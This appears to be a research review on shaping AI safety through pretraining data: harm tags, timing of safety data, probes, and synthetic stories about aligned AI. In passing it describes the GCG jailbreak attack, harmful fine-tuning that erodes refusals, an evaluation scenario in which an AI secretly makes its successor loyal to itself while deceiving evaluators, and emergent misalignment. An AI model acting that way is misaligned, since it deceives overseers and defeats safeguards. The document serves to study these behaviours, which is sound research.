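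The last intervention tags harmful text without otherwise changing it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning roughly "this may be unsafe", at random positions in harmful passages, totaling 5% of each passage's length. Safe text never contains the tag. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give the tag about a 5% chance of coming next at any point in a harmful passage and almost no chance elsewhere, so the probability it assigns to the tag can be used to detect harmful text.

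SafeBeam uses that detector for decoding, the process of choosing the model's output from its predicted probabilities. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tags. SafeBeam keeps several partial answers going at once. At each step it checks how likely the tag is to come next in each one, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

All the models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, and afterwards almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared only after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no harmful content. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

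| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe and rephrased text | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |

With the tags as well, the rate was about 8%. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also describes the released model, SafeLM, as considerably more robust after training on GSM8K than a model given safety data only in post-training, though possibly weaker at general tasks.

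Removing everything unsafe made the models less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another cause, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is that models can infer harmful content from harmless text. Li and colleagues trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. When they removed every statement of the form "this harm can be caused by that drug" but left in warnings about side effects, the models could still infer the removed statements. After harmless fine-tuning, they gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. When the harmful statements were rewritten instead of removed, the rate was 62%, so the benefit of rephrasing probably depends on the content of the rewritten text. Maini and colleagues' rewrites explained the harm at length, while Li and colleagues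 used a fixed template that described it as dangerous.

Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on the tags during pretraining with one trained on them only in instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the first complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. The researchers conclude that the association has to form in pretraining. However, the second model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rephrased text and refusals. Those alone had cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so their absence could explain some of the gap. The first model also had far more tagged text to learn from.

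SafeLM's robustness also has limits. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its rate of harmful compliance rose above 75%, as did that of a model with no safety pretraining. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. SafeLM therefore had good retention after maths training but poor resistance to training that opposed its safety.

### The same interventions started at three points

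Maini and colleagues used their data from the first token of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested whether the data was needed that early. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. Every model started on safe web text. For three of them, the team added the interventions to the mix after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens and kept them there until the end. A fourth model, labelled 100%, was trained only on safe text.

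Each model was tested as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after one pass over GSM8K, with both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam at each stage. The tests also included an attack called GCG, which searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes the model start its answer with "Sure" when added to a harmful request.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
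|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained without the interventions was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for safe-only data. As in their study, the differences were clearest after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

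The interventions had little effect on how often models refused harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, starting early made the models slightly more helpful. With SafeBeam, starting early led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models gave were better.

All three models that received the interventions got them during the last 240 billion tokens, and they differed only in the first 60% of the run. The experiment therefore measures what earlier safety data adds when the last 40% of pretraining already contains plenty of it. For base models under ordinary sampling, earlier data seems to have added little, since starting at 60% was among the best choices. After training on GSM8K, starting at 20% was better than starting at 60%, so the data between those points probably made the behaviour more durable. Extending the safety data back to the first token gave no further benefit under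 ordinary sampling and may have done some harm.

This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the early-exposure view. If shaping early representations were the main effect, the model that started safety training at 0% should have done best after GSM8K fine-tuning under every decoding method. The elasticity formula also fits poorly, because it predicts that this model, which had the largest safety dataset, would lose the least safety. A weaker version of the early-exposure view, in which the first fifth of training matters little but the middle matters a good deal, fits better.

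### Why the decoding method changes the ranking

The amount of tagged text could explain much of the SafeBeam column. If the mix stayed the same once the interventions began, the model that started at 0% saw 1.25 times as much tagged text as the one that started at 20%, and 2.5 times as much as the one that started at 60%. SafeBeam depends on predicting the tag accurately, so more tagged text should help whenever in the run the model sees it. To show that tagged text helps more when it comes early, Sam and colleagues would have had to give every model the same number of tagged passages.

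Under ordinary sampling, the amount of data could explain why 20% beat 60% after GSM8K, but it can't easily explain why 20% beat 0%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may form more durable alignment if it first trains on a large amount of general, safe text. Alternatively, the tagged passages may do some harm, because they consist of real harmful text and the model sees more of it with an earlier start. SafeBeam may offset that exposure by using the tags to steer the model away from harmful answers. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tags, so the model would only have had more practice at predicting harmful text. Comparing start times with and without tags under ordinary sampling would help to separate these explanations.

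Chance may also have affected the results. Each pretraining run took 32 high-end GPUs for six or seven days, so it is expensive to repeat runs to see how much the results vary. The difference between runs with and without the interventions is easier to trust than the ranking of neighbouring start times.

The GCG result is the hardest to explain with any of these accounts. The attack targets the opening words of a response, where fine-tuned safety is concentrated, and SafeBeam was more robust to it in models that started safety training at 20% or 60% of pretraining. So the earliest start did not do best on every test, even with SafeBeam, the decoding method that favoured it most.

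### What the linear probes measured

Sam and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to see what information they contain. Theirs classified texts as safe or harmful, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. They ran each text through a model, took the activations $h$ at its last token, and fitted a logistic regression:

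$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are trained, and the language model stays fixed. Sam and colleagues trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 harmful texts and tested it on others. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful text above a random safe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

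They repeated this at the first, 13th and last layers of the base and instruction-tuned models. The last layer separated the texts best. Starting safety training earlier gave better separation, slightly without the tags and more clearly with them. The model that had tags from the beginning gave the best separation.

A linear probe is too simple to derive what makes a text harmful, so if it succeeds, the model's activations must already separate harmful from safe text. The safety data therefore seems to have improved the models' recognition of harm, and more so when training on it started early.

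The effect of the tags is less surprising than it looks, though. A language model computes the score for each possible next token from its last-layer activations, and apart from a normalisation step that computation is linear:

$$z_{\text{tag}} = u_{\text{tag}} \cdot h$$

Training the model to expect the tag in harmful text therefore trains it to make $u_{\text{tag}} \cdot h$ high for harmful text and low for safe text. A probe can do well just by finding a direction close to $u_{\text{tag}}$. Because the training objective rewards this separation almost directly, better separation in the last layer needn't mean that the model represents harm differently in general. The smaller gain without tags is better evidence of a general change.

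A model can also recognise harm without acting on it, as Guo and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning. In the start-time study, separation in the last layer improved steadily the earlier safety training started. But after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the safest model under ordinary sampling was the one that started safety training about 20% of the way through pretraining. If separation in the last layer determined durable behaviour, the model with the earliest start should have been the safest.

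Sam and colleagues report probe results for base and instruction-tuned models, before the maths training on GSM8K. To connect separation with durability, they would need to measure separation again after that training and check whether the models that kept more of it also stayed safer.

### Why "earlier is better" is a misreading

Later papers sometimes cite the study for a simpler result. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), which has its own evidence and theory for early exposure, cites it as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin. This is true for the probes and most of the SafeBeam tests, but not for ordinary sampling, which is how people normally run language models, or for the GCG attack with SafeBeam.

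The study's wording partly explains the version that Feng and colleagues cite. Its abstract says that no single start time is best. But the discussion of base models first says that earlier interventions consistently improve safety, then reports that starting at 20% and 60% did best. The conclusion stresses the gains from starting at 0% or 20%, so a reader who goes straight to it could easily come away with the version that Feng and colleagues cite.

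The evidence also doesn't show that late placement works as well as starting early. The latest start in the start-time study covered 240 billion tokens, or 40% of the run, while Tice and colleagues put their AI stories into a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens. No model in the start-time study received the interventions only during annealing. None received them early and then stopped, either, so the results can't show whether the effects of early safety data last without later reinforcement.

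Li and colleagues give a reason to think that a late start might be enough, at least for larger models. They insert a short safety judgement after every passage of pretraining text and every response in fine-tuning. A model with 1.7 billion weights caught 91% of unsafe responses when it had these judgements in both stages, and 80% when it had them only in fine-tuning. Both versions stayed robust after training on maths mixed with a few of their original fine-tuning examples. Under harmful fine-tuning, the version that had learned to make the judgements only in fine-tuning lost the habit much faster.

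But larger fine-tuning-only models were better at spotting unsafe text quickly, and Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might get most of the benefit from judgements in only the later part of pretraining, though they did not train a model that way. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing late data alone, but with a different kind of text. They trained finished base models on about 200 million tokens of safety and general reasoning data before SFT, and the models kept most of their safety even when the SFT data contained no safety examples.

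## Stories about aligned AI: throughout training, in midtraining or in the last 1%

The start-time study had no models that received alignment data only late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained such models and compared them with one that received similar data throughout. Their data describes how AI systems behave, whereas the earlier safety data mostly concerned harmful requests and sensitive topics.

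Ordinary web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues started from the worry that a model trained on this text and then told to act as an AI assistant might predict that the assistant behaves the same way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, documents about well-behaved AI should have the opposite effect.

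### The questions and the documents

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts, a fictional forecast and a textbook, all about AI safety.

In one question, an AI has to design and train its own successor, and it has found techniques that could give the successor either the goals its developers specified or loyalty to the current AI's values. The aligned option is to follow the developers' specification, even though the current AI's preferences may then disappear. The misaligned option is to make the successor loyal to the current AI while making it look aligned to evaluators. In every question, the misaligned option is tempting because it offers something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from shutdown.

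The score is the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the options in both orders). A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team had other language models write documents about AIs in similar situations. For each question, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries, so "stories" is a loose name for them. They also include the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option. In total, there are 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, an average of roughly 740 tokens per document.

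The other 1,503 questions came from the textbook. The team wrote no documents for them, so these questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

### Three placements

The models have 6.9 billion weights. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the test format. A baseline model got no synthetic documents. The others got documents about aligned AI at different points:

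| Placement | Aligned documents (tokens) | General text alongside them (tokens) | Documents as a share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 550 billion | About 1% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 50 billion | About 1% |
| Last 1% | 500 million | 500 million | 50% |

The last row is continued pretraining. The team trained the finished baseline model on another billion tokens, half of them documents and half replay from midtraining. Tice and colleagues call this the final 1% of base-model training, although a billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%. The learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining, and they raised it again to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times the peak they later used for SFT. This placement looks a lot like fine-tuning, since it consists of only about 240 steps on a finished model.

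Two of the comparisons are better controlled than they appear in the table. The model trained on documents throughout had the same midtraining mix as the midtraining-only model, so the two differ only in the 5 billion tokens of earlier documents. The midtraining-only and last-1% models were trained on the same 500 million tokens of documents, so any difference between these two models must come from how and when they were trained on those documents.

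### Before post-training, the latest documents had the largest effect

The baseline model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time on the questions with matching documents. The rate was 9.2% with aligned documents throughout training, 6.0% with them only in midtraining, and 0.9% with them only in the last 1%. The ranking was the same on the textbook questions, where the rates were 39.6% for the baseline, then 5.9%, 4.3% and 0.6%.

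The team also trained models on the documents about misaligned AI, and the effect again grew with later placement. The misaligned rate was 50.8% when those documents appeared throughout training, 67.2% when they appeared only in midtraining, and 73.5% when they appeared in the last 1%.

The model with eleven times as many documents changed the least, whichever kind of document it got, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The scores also levelled off fairly early in midtraining, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that far fewer documents might have been enough.

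The gap between midtraining and the last 1% probably has more to do with the surrounding text. Both stages used the same batch size and the same shape of learning-rate schedule. The documents made up 1% of each batch for about 12,000 steps in midtraining, and half of each batch for about 240 steps in the last 1%. Share times steps is about 120 in both cases, so the documents contributed roughly equally to the weight updates, ignoring how modern optimisers rescale each update. But in midtraining they were mixed with a hundred times as much general text. The last-1% model was also tested immediately after training on its documents, when their effect should have been strongest.

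### After post-training, the last 1% nearly matched the whole run

Every model then went through the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's. SFT made two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and DPO used roughly 260,000 pairs of responses. Unusually, SFT counted every token toward the loss, including those in user messages.

The team repeated the test with different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

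| Aligned documents | Base model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Last 1% | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Without a system prompt, the model trained on the documents throughout did only 2 points better than the one trained on them in the last 1%. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the two did equally well. Changing the wording of the questions shifts the results by nearly 2 points, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish the two models. Adding about a tenth as much data at the end gave nearly the same result.

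Late placement is also cheaper, because the late models could reuse most of the baseline's training run, and a complete run costs about $35,000 in computing time. On general ability tests, the two late models scored 2 points below the baseline on average, compared with 4 points for the model trained on the documents throughout.

The midtraining-only model did much worse. Tice and colleagues give the 13.2% and the 15.2% when they discuss the placements, but not the 24.2%, and they write in their introduction that midtraining alone captures the majority of the benefit. Whether it does depends on the prompt. With no system prompt, midtraining lowered the baseline's rate by 10.7 points and documents throughout training lowered it by 21.7, so midtraining captured just under half of the benefit. It captured 73% with the "AI assistant" prompt and 81% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.

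The prompt also affects the retention score, which is the share of a model's advantage over the baseline that survived post-training. The base-model questions began by telling the model that it was an AI, so the "AI assistant" column is the closest match. Using that column, the retention score is 81% for documents throughout training, 54% for midtraining only and 61% for the last 1%.

The last-1% model reached nearly the same final score as the model trained on the documents throughout, but it lost much more of its alignment during post-training. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 1 in 111 to 1 in 7, while the other model's rose from 1 in 11 to 1 in 8. Some of the alignment the last-1% model had before post-training was evidently fragile. Tice and colleagues attribute the general rise in misalignment to a mismatch in subject. Their documents are about deception and power-seeking, whereas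 the safety examples in post-training mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information.

The team repeated all three placements after removing most text about AI from the training data. Without a system prompt, the last-1% model now did best, at 11.9%, against 15.6% for the model with documents throughout and 20.4% for the midtraining-only model. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the model with documents throughout did best, at 7.3%, and the other two scored about 12.5%.

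The two versions of the training data, two sets of questions and four prompts give 16 comparisons. Adding the documents only in midtraining came last in 15 of them, and adding them throughout training came first in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, since they involve only six models, but the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain midtraining's poor results.

### Dose and timing

This order is hard to explain with any simple rule about timing. Midtraining should have beaten the last 1% if earlier data were always more durable, and it should have beaten documents throughout training if later data were always stronger.

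The most informative comparison for the early-exposure view is between midtraining only and documents throughout. Before post-training, the model with the extra 5 billion tokens of early documents scored slightly worse. After post-training, it scored much better, at 12.4% against 20.2% with the "AI assistant" prompt. The early documents seem to have made the behaviour more durable without making it stronger at first.

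But the team also used eleven times as many tokens of documents when it spread them over the whole run. To separate the effect of quantity from that of timing, the team would have needed a model with 500 million tokens of documents spread over the whole run, at about 0.1% of the mix, or one with 5.5 billion tokens at the end.

The documents about misaligned AI give a stronger hint that timing matters. These are the misaligned rates after post-training:

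| Misaligned documents | No system prompt | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Midtraining only | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Last 1% | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Adding documents about misaligned AI late in training made the final model worse than the baseline, as expected, but including such documents throughout training made it better. Using more of them should strengthen the effect, or leave it unchanged once it has levelled off, so quantity alone is a poor explanation for the reversal.

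Tice and colleagues point to earlier work on toxic text, which suggests that a model exposed to bad behaviour early becomes easier to steer away from it in post-training. If that is right, early documents showing either aligned or misaligned conduct might teach a model to tell the two apart, and post-training could then build on that distinction. Late documents would mostly change which kind of conduct the model expects from an AI. A test of the base model alone would miss this difference.

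The reversal might be an accident of one run, however. The researchers could afford to train each model only once, and their reported error margins reflect variation between question wordings, not between training runs. The model with misaligned documents throughout had also behaved strangely before post-training. Its misaligned rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data hadn't changed, and the researchers found no obvious configuration error that would explain the drop.

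### What the test can measure

The baseline's 44.7% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it may reflect a lack of knowledge about how an AI should behave more than a tendency to misbehave. It is easier to teach such a model which answer to expect than to overcome an established tendency.

The questions are also easy for better models. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the questions are valid, but it also shows that a model can identify the aligned answers without being disposed to choose them. The post-trained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with no system prompt, the same as the last-1% model. Olmo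 3 is far more capable, scoring 86% on a school maths test compared with 36% for the last-1% model, so better general training may have had much the same effect on these questions as the targeted documents.

Another problem is that the team wrote the documents to match the questions. The effect was about as large on the textbook questions, which reduces this concern, but those questions still describe the same kinds of dilemma in the same format. An experiment with different documents suggests that the match matters a lot. The team added two collections of fiction to midtraining, in models whose data had little other text about AI. One was 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other was 346 million tokens of stories, produced by writers and models, about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both did far worse than the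 matched documents, although they were similar in size and added at the same point in training.

This could mean the matched documents worked mainly because they resembled the test. Fiction is also mostly plot and scenery, and the researchers later estimated that their stories had perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of conduct as the matched documents. Either way, the content of the documents made a large difference when their placement was the same.

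Personality tests also suggest a narrow effect. The matched documents lowered the base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed the Big Five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the difference in those two scores. The case that these documents produced a disposition is therefore weak.

All the scores come from a single choice between two written options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their models were too weak to handle. They also used no reinforcement learning, and their post-training neither targeted nor opposed the behaviours in the questions, so this was a fairly easy test of retention. Baines and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Tice authors, later used fine-tuning examples that did oppose the documents, and late placement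 did much worse. OpenAI has since tried the same kind of document on a larger model with reinforcement learning.

### Further training, harmless and harmful

In an early draft posted online for comments, Tice and colleagues made the stronger claim that pretraining on aligned documents gives "alignment-in-depth". They had fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, with no safety content. The baseline model and the one trained on misaligned documents returned to their rates of misalignment from before post-training. The models trained on less text about AI, or on aligned documents, stayed aligned or improved. This looked like the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe.

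The result disappeared when the test was repeated with more data and a slightly different mix. A footnote added to the draft reads "we were mostly reading tea leaves". The paper describes the larger test, which used 728 million tokens in 1.86 million conversations. The models generally stayed at the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. The appendix's description of this test doesn't name the placements, so we can't tell from it whether aligned documents from the last 1% are as durable as those from the whole run.

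Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment pretraining robustly changes the final model. That is fair, but the baseline model also kept what it had gained from post-training, so the test gives no evidence that the effect of the documents lasts longer than the effect of fine-tuning. The test was also mild, because the models had already trained on the same multiple-choice data in midtraining and again in SFT, and SFT had included plenty of Python.

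Fine-tuning on harmful data gave a clearer result. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The team tested for this by using LoRA to fine-tune four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to the training, and another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence.

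All four models became misaligned: the baseline, one trained with most text about AI removed, one trained with aligned documents throughout, and one trained with misaligned documents throughout. None did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the model trained with aligned documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

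This experiment didn't include the late placements, but its result counts against the idea that interleaved exposure gives a model a deep disposition. The model with aligned documents throughout training had the best retention of the three and still had no useful resistance. O'Brien, one of the paper's authors, has since described follow-up work on training data that explains misaligned behaviour away, so that a model which picks up some of that behaviour in post-training doesn't become generally misaligned. The results so far are "modestly positive", and the group doesn't consider the method ready for production. Geodesic Research, the lab that ran the study, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training.

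### The request for a fine-tuning baseline

One reader of the early draft asked whether its results came from the order of the data or from its content. To test this, the reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same synthetic documents, then giving it the same post-training and further fine-tuning as the other models. If it stayed aligned just as well, the results would be due to the content, and inserting the documents during pretraining would have no special advantage. The reader gave this outcome a 50% chance and suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions.

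The researchers replied that they planned to study how much data the method needs and how the training stages differ. They also gave two reasons to prefer earlier placement even if the documents had the same effect in fine-tuning. Developers may want to keep the last steps of training for capabilities, which further fine-tuning often damages. A model that enters post-training already well aligned may also be less likely to pick up a misaligned character there and hide it from its trainers.

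The draft inserted its aligned documents only during midtraining. The published paper added the other two placements, and its last-1% model is close to what the reader proposed. It is an ordinary base model that was effectively fine-tuned on the synthetic documents and then given the standard post-training. The main difference from the proposal is that replay data was mixed in with the documents. Without a system prompt, this model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, against 24.2% for the midtraining-only model, with the same 500 million tokens of documents. Training on the documents after the base model was finished therefore worked better than mixing them into midtraining, which favours the deflationary answer.

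All three placements come before SFT. No model in the study trained on the documents after SFT, so the study doesn't show whether the documents need to come before the model becomes an assistant. No model received the same lessons as example conversations either, so it's also unclear whether the lessons need to be in documents.

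## Safety text in the last 500 million tokens before fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in pretraining changed a model's choices, but post-training weakened the change. Late data could also have an effect that appears only when the model trains further. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found such an effect in small models, using safety text and refusals of harmful requests.

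### Six copies of one checkpoint

The researchers started with a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, taken 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They made six copies and, in a stage they call the final window, trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source: generic web text, filtered web text, normative discourse (writing about what people ought to do), mathematics, synthetic educational text or safety text. All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, and then the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by AI.

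This is continued pretraining without replay, but on a base model that was far from fully trained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the model's full run was 4 trillion tokens plus an annealing stage of 50 billion, so the copies split off about 1% of the way through. The safety text was therefore late only in that SFT came next. After SFT, the copies still scored around 25% on a four-option knowledge test, which is what guessing would give.

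The learning rate in the window was 7.45 × 10⁻⁵. At 49 billion tokens the original run was still close to its peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the learning rate dropped roughly fivefold when the window began. The published schedule works out to almost exactly 7.45 × 10⁻⁵ at 4 trillion tokens, where the original pretraining stopped. The window therefore trained an early checkpoint at the learning rate normally reached at the end of a full run.

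Lu and colleagues repeated the 219-million-token safety corpus to fill the 500-million-token window. The corpus contains many harmful scenarios and a lot of third-person safety critique. A passage might describe someone asking how to track an ex-partner's phone, give a draft reply, and explain why sending it would be dangerous. When Lu and colleagues counted keywords in 4,000 documents from each corpus, they found less explicit refusal language in the safety text than in the normative text.

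All six copies learned to refuse during SFT anyway, because the SFT data included safety examples. The experiment therefore tests whether safety text seen just before fine-tuning makes the refusals learned from SFT conversations harder to lose.

### Refusal erosion and protection

DPO on UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, and as a side effect the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Let $R_b(\theta)$ be the percentage of harmful requests in test $b$ that a model with weights $\theta$ refuses. For the copy trained on corpus $c$, with weights $\theta_c^S$ after SFT and $\theta_c^D$ after DPO, the refusal erosion is

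$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^S) - R_b(\theta_c^D)$$

and the protection is how much less refusal that copy loses than the one trained on generic web text:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, refusal fell by 11.7 points during DPO for the web-text model and by 8.4 points for the safety-text model, so the protection is 3.3 points. The table gives the erosion on all three tests, averaged over three runs, and includes a copy of the model that went straight to SFT without a final window.

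| Test | No window | Web text | Safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Overall | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Two-thirds of the overall protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe requests. Only three of those requests overlapped with the source of the safety corpus, so memorised test questions don't explain the result. In BeaverTails, 196 of 1,000 requests overlapped, and Lu and colleagues removed them before computing the scores.

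Even generic web text reduced the erosion by 5.6 points compared with no window, possibly because the drop in learning rate lets the weights settle before SFT begins. The protection score compares safety text with web text, so it excludes this general benefit.

The overall refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 57.3% in the web-text model and from 88.2% to 64.2% in the safety-text model, so the safety text prevented about a quarter of the drop.

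### The models looked alike after SFT

Before DPO, the safety-text model refused slightly less than the web-text model, and all six copies were within a few points of each other on general ability and following instructions. A developer comparing them at that stage would have had no reason to choose the one trained on safety text. Its advantage appeared partway through DPO. Both models' refusal rates were falling, but the safety-text model's fell more slowly, so it began to refuse more than the web-text model.

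Calling the copies "alike" after SFT slightly overstates their similarity. None differed significantly from the safety-text copy, but with only three runs each, this test can miss real differences. A test across all six copies gave an F value of 3.3, just above the usual threshold of about 3.1 for this design. The differences were small, though, and the most important one was in the wrong direction to explain the later result.

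The usual retention score is meaningless for this effect because it divides by the advantage before later training, which here was slightly negative. An experimenter who tested only after SFT would have concluded that the documents did nothing. Feng and colleagues report similarly hidden differences for capabilities learned through early exposure.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000, with a reward for correct answers. Both reached about 59% accuracy on new problems, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. On another arithmetic task, combining given numbers to reach a target, both reached 40% accuracy, while the web-text model lost 18.2 points and the safety-text model lost 10.5. Neither task involves safety,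 and the models learned each equally well, so the safety-text model's smaller losses were not the result of learning less.

The safety text also helped with different preference data. With about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the model lost 9.1 points after web text and 6.8 after safety text. These losses were much smaller than with the earlier preference data, but the safety text again prevented about a quarter of the loss. In Pythia, another family of open models, the losses from a checkpoint of about the same age were 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. The Pythia model trained on safety text scored almost 5 points lower than the one trained on web text after SFT, but 10 points higher after DPO.

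The three runs behind each average repeated SFT, DPO and the tests but shared the same training on the final window, so they don't show how much results would vary if that training were repeated. An independent replication on Pythia helps address this, as does a version of the safety window that used its 219 million tokens only once and gave nearly the same protection as the full 500 million.

Lu and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation and mostly ruled out the candidates they tested. DPO changed the weights of both models by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so the safety-text model's weights were not simply harder to change. The two models' activations also changed by similar amounts, and a projection onto the direction that earlier research associates with refusing didn't cleanly separate the models. The study's result concerns retention, one of the four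 tests of depth, and no matching internal change has been found so far.

### Only some kinds of text help

The filtered web text and the mathematics gave no protection, which suggests that the safety text's effect is related to alignment and doesn't come from careful, high-quality text in general. Normative discourse helped mildly on AdvBench and XSTest but hurt on BeaverTails, and its overall effect was close to zero.

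The normative corpus had more refusal language and plenty of moral content, but it did not help consistently. This is some evidence against the idea that reading about right and wrong in general makes a model more robustly aligned. Lu and colleagues suggest that the text has to be close to the later task. In their explanation, refusals supported by reasoning about specific harms are harder to erode than refusals that are only a matter of phrasing. The keyword counts are consistent with this, but they only describe the corpora, so they can't show what the models learned.

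The synthetic educational text gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, the model trained on it had an overall refusal rate not significantly different from the safety-text model's. Lu and colleagues count this as a partial exception. The exception is fairly large, because most of the safety text's advantage also comes from XSTest. Part of the effect may come from something the two corpora share, such as explanatory prose. Training on explanations of an unrelated subject, written in the style of the safety corpus, would help test this.

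### The same two corpora in opposite orders

To test placement, Lu and colleagues trained two copies on both the safety text and the filtered web text. One copy got the safety text last and the other got it first. The total amount of each corpus was the same, as were SFT and DPO. These are the points of refusal that each lost during DPO:

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
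| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The average loss was 20.9 points with the safety text last and 35.9 with it first. One window of ordinary text after the safety text was enough to remove the benefit. The safety-first model's losses on AdvBench and XSTest were within about a point of those of the model trained only on generic web text, and it lost more than that model on BeaverTails.

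"First" here means one window earlier. Both copies had already read 49 billion tokens of general text, and the safety text came either right after that or one window later. Neither copy got it at the start of pretraining or mixed thinly with other data. The control therefore compares two late placements, and it is not evidence against interleaved exposure, which keeps supplying the data until the end, as in the experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues.

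A closer test of interleaving would compare two models trained on the same documents, spread throughout pretraining for one and saved for the end for the other, which the order control did not do. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It attaches written reflections to selected pretraining documents. One model trains on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in the cooldown stage at the end, when the annotated documents are repeated and only the reflections count towards the loss. Both models therefore learn from the same set of tokens.

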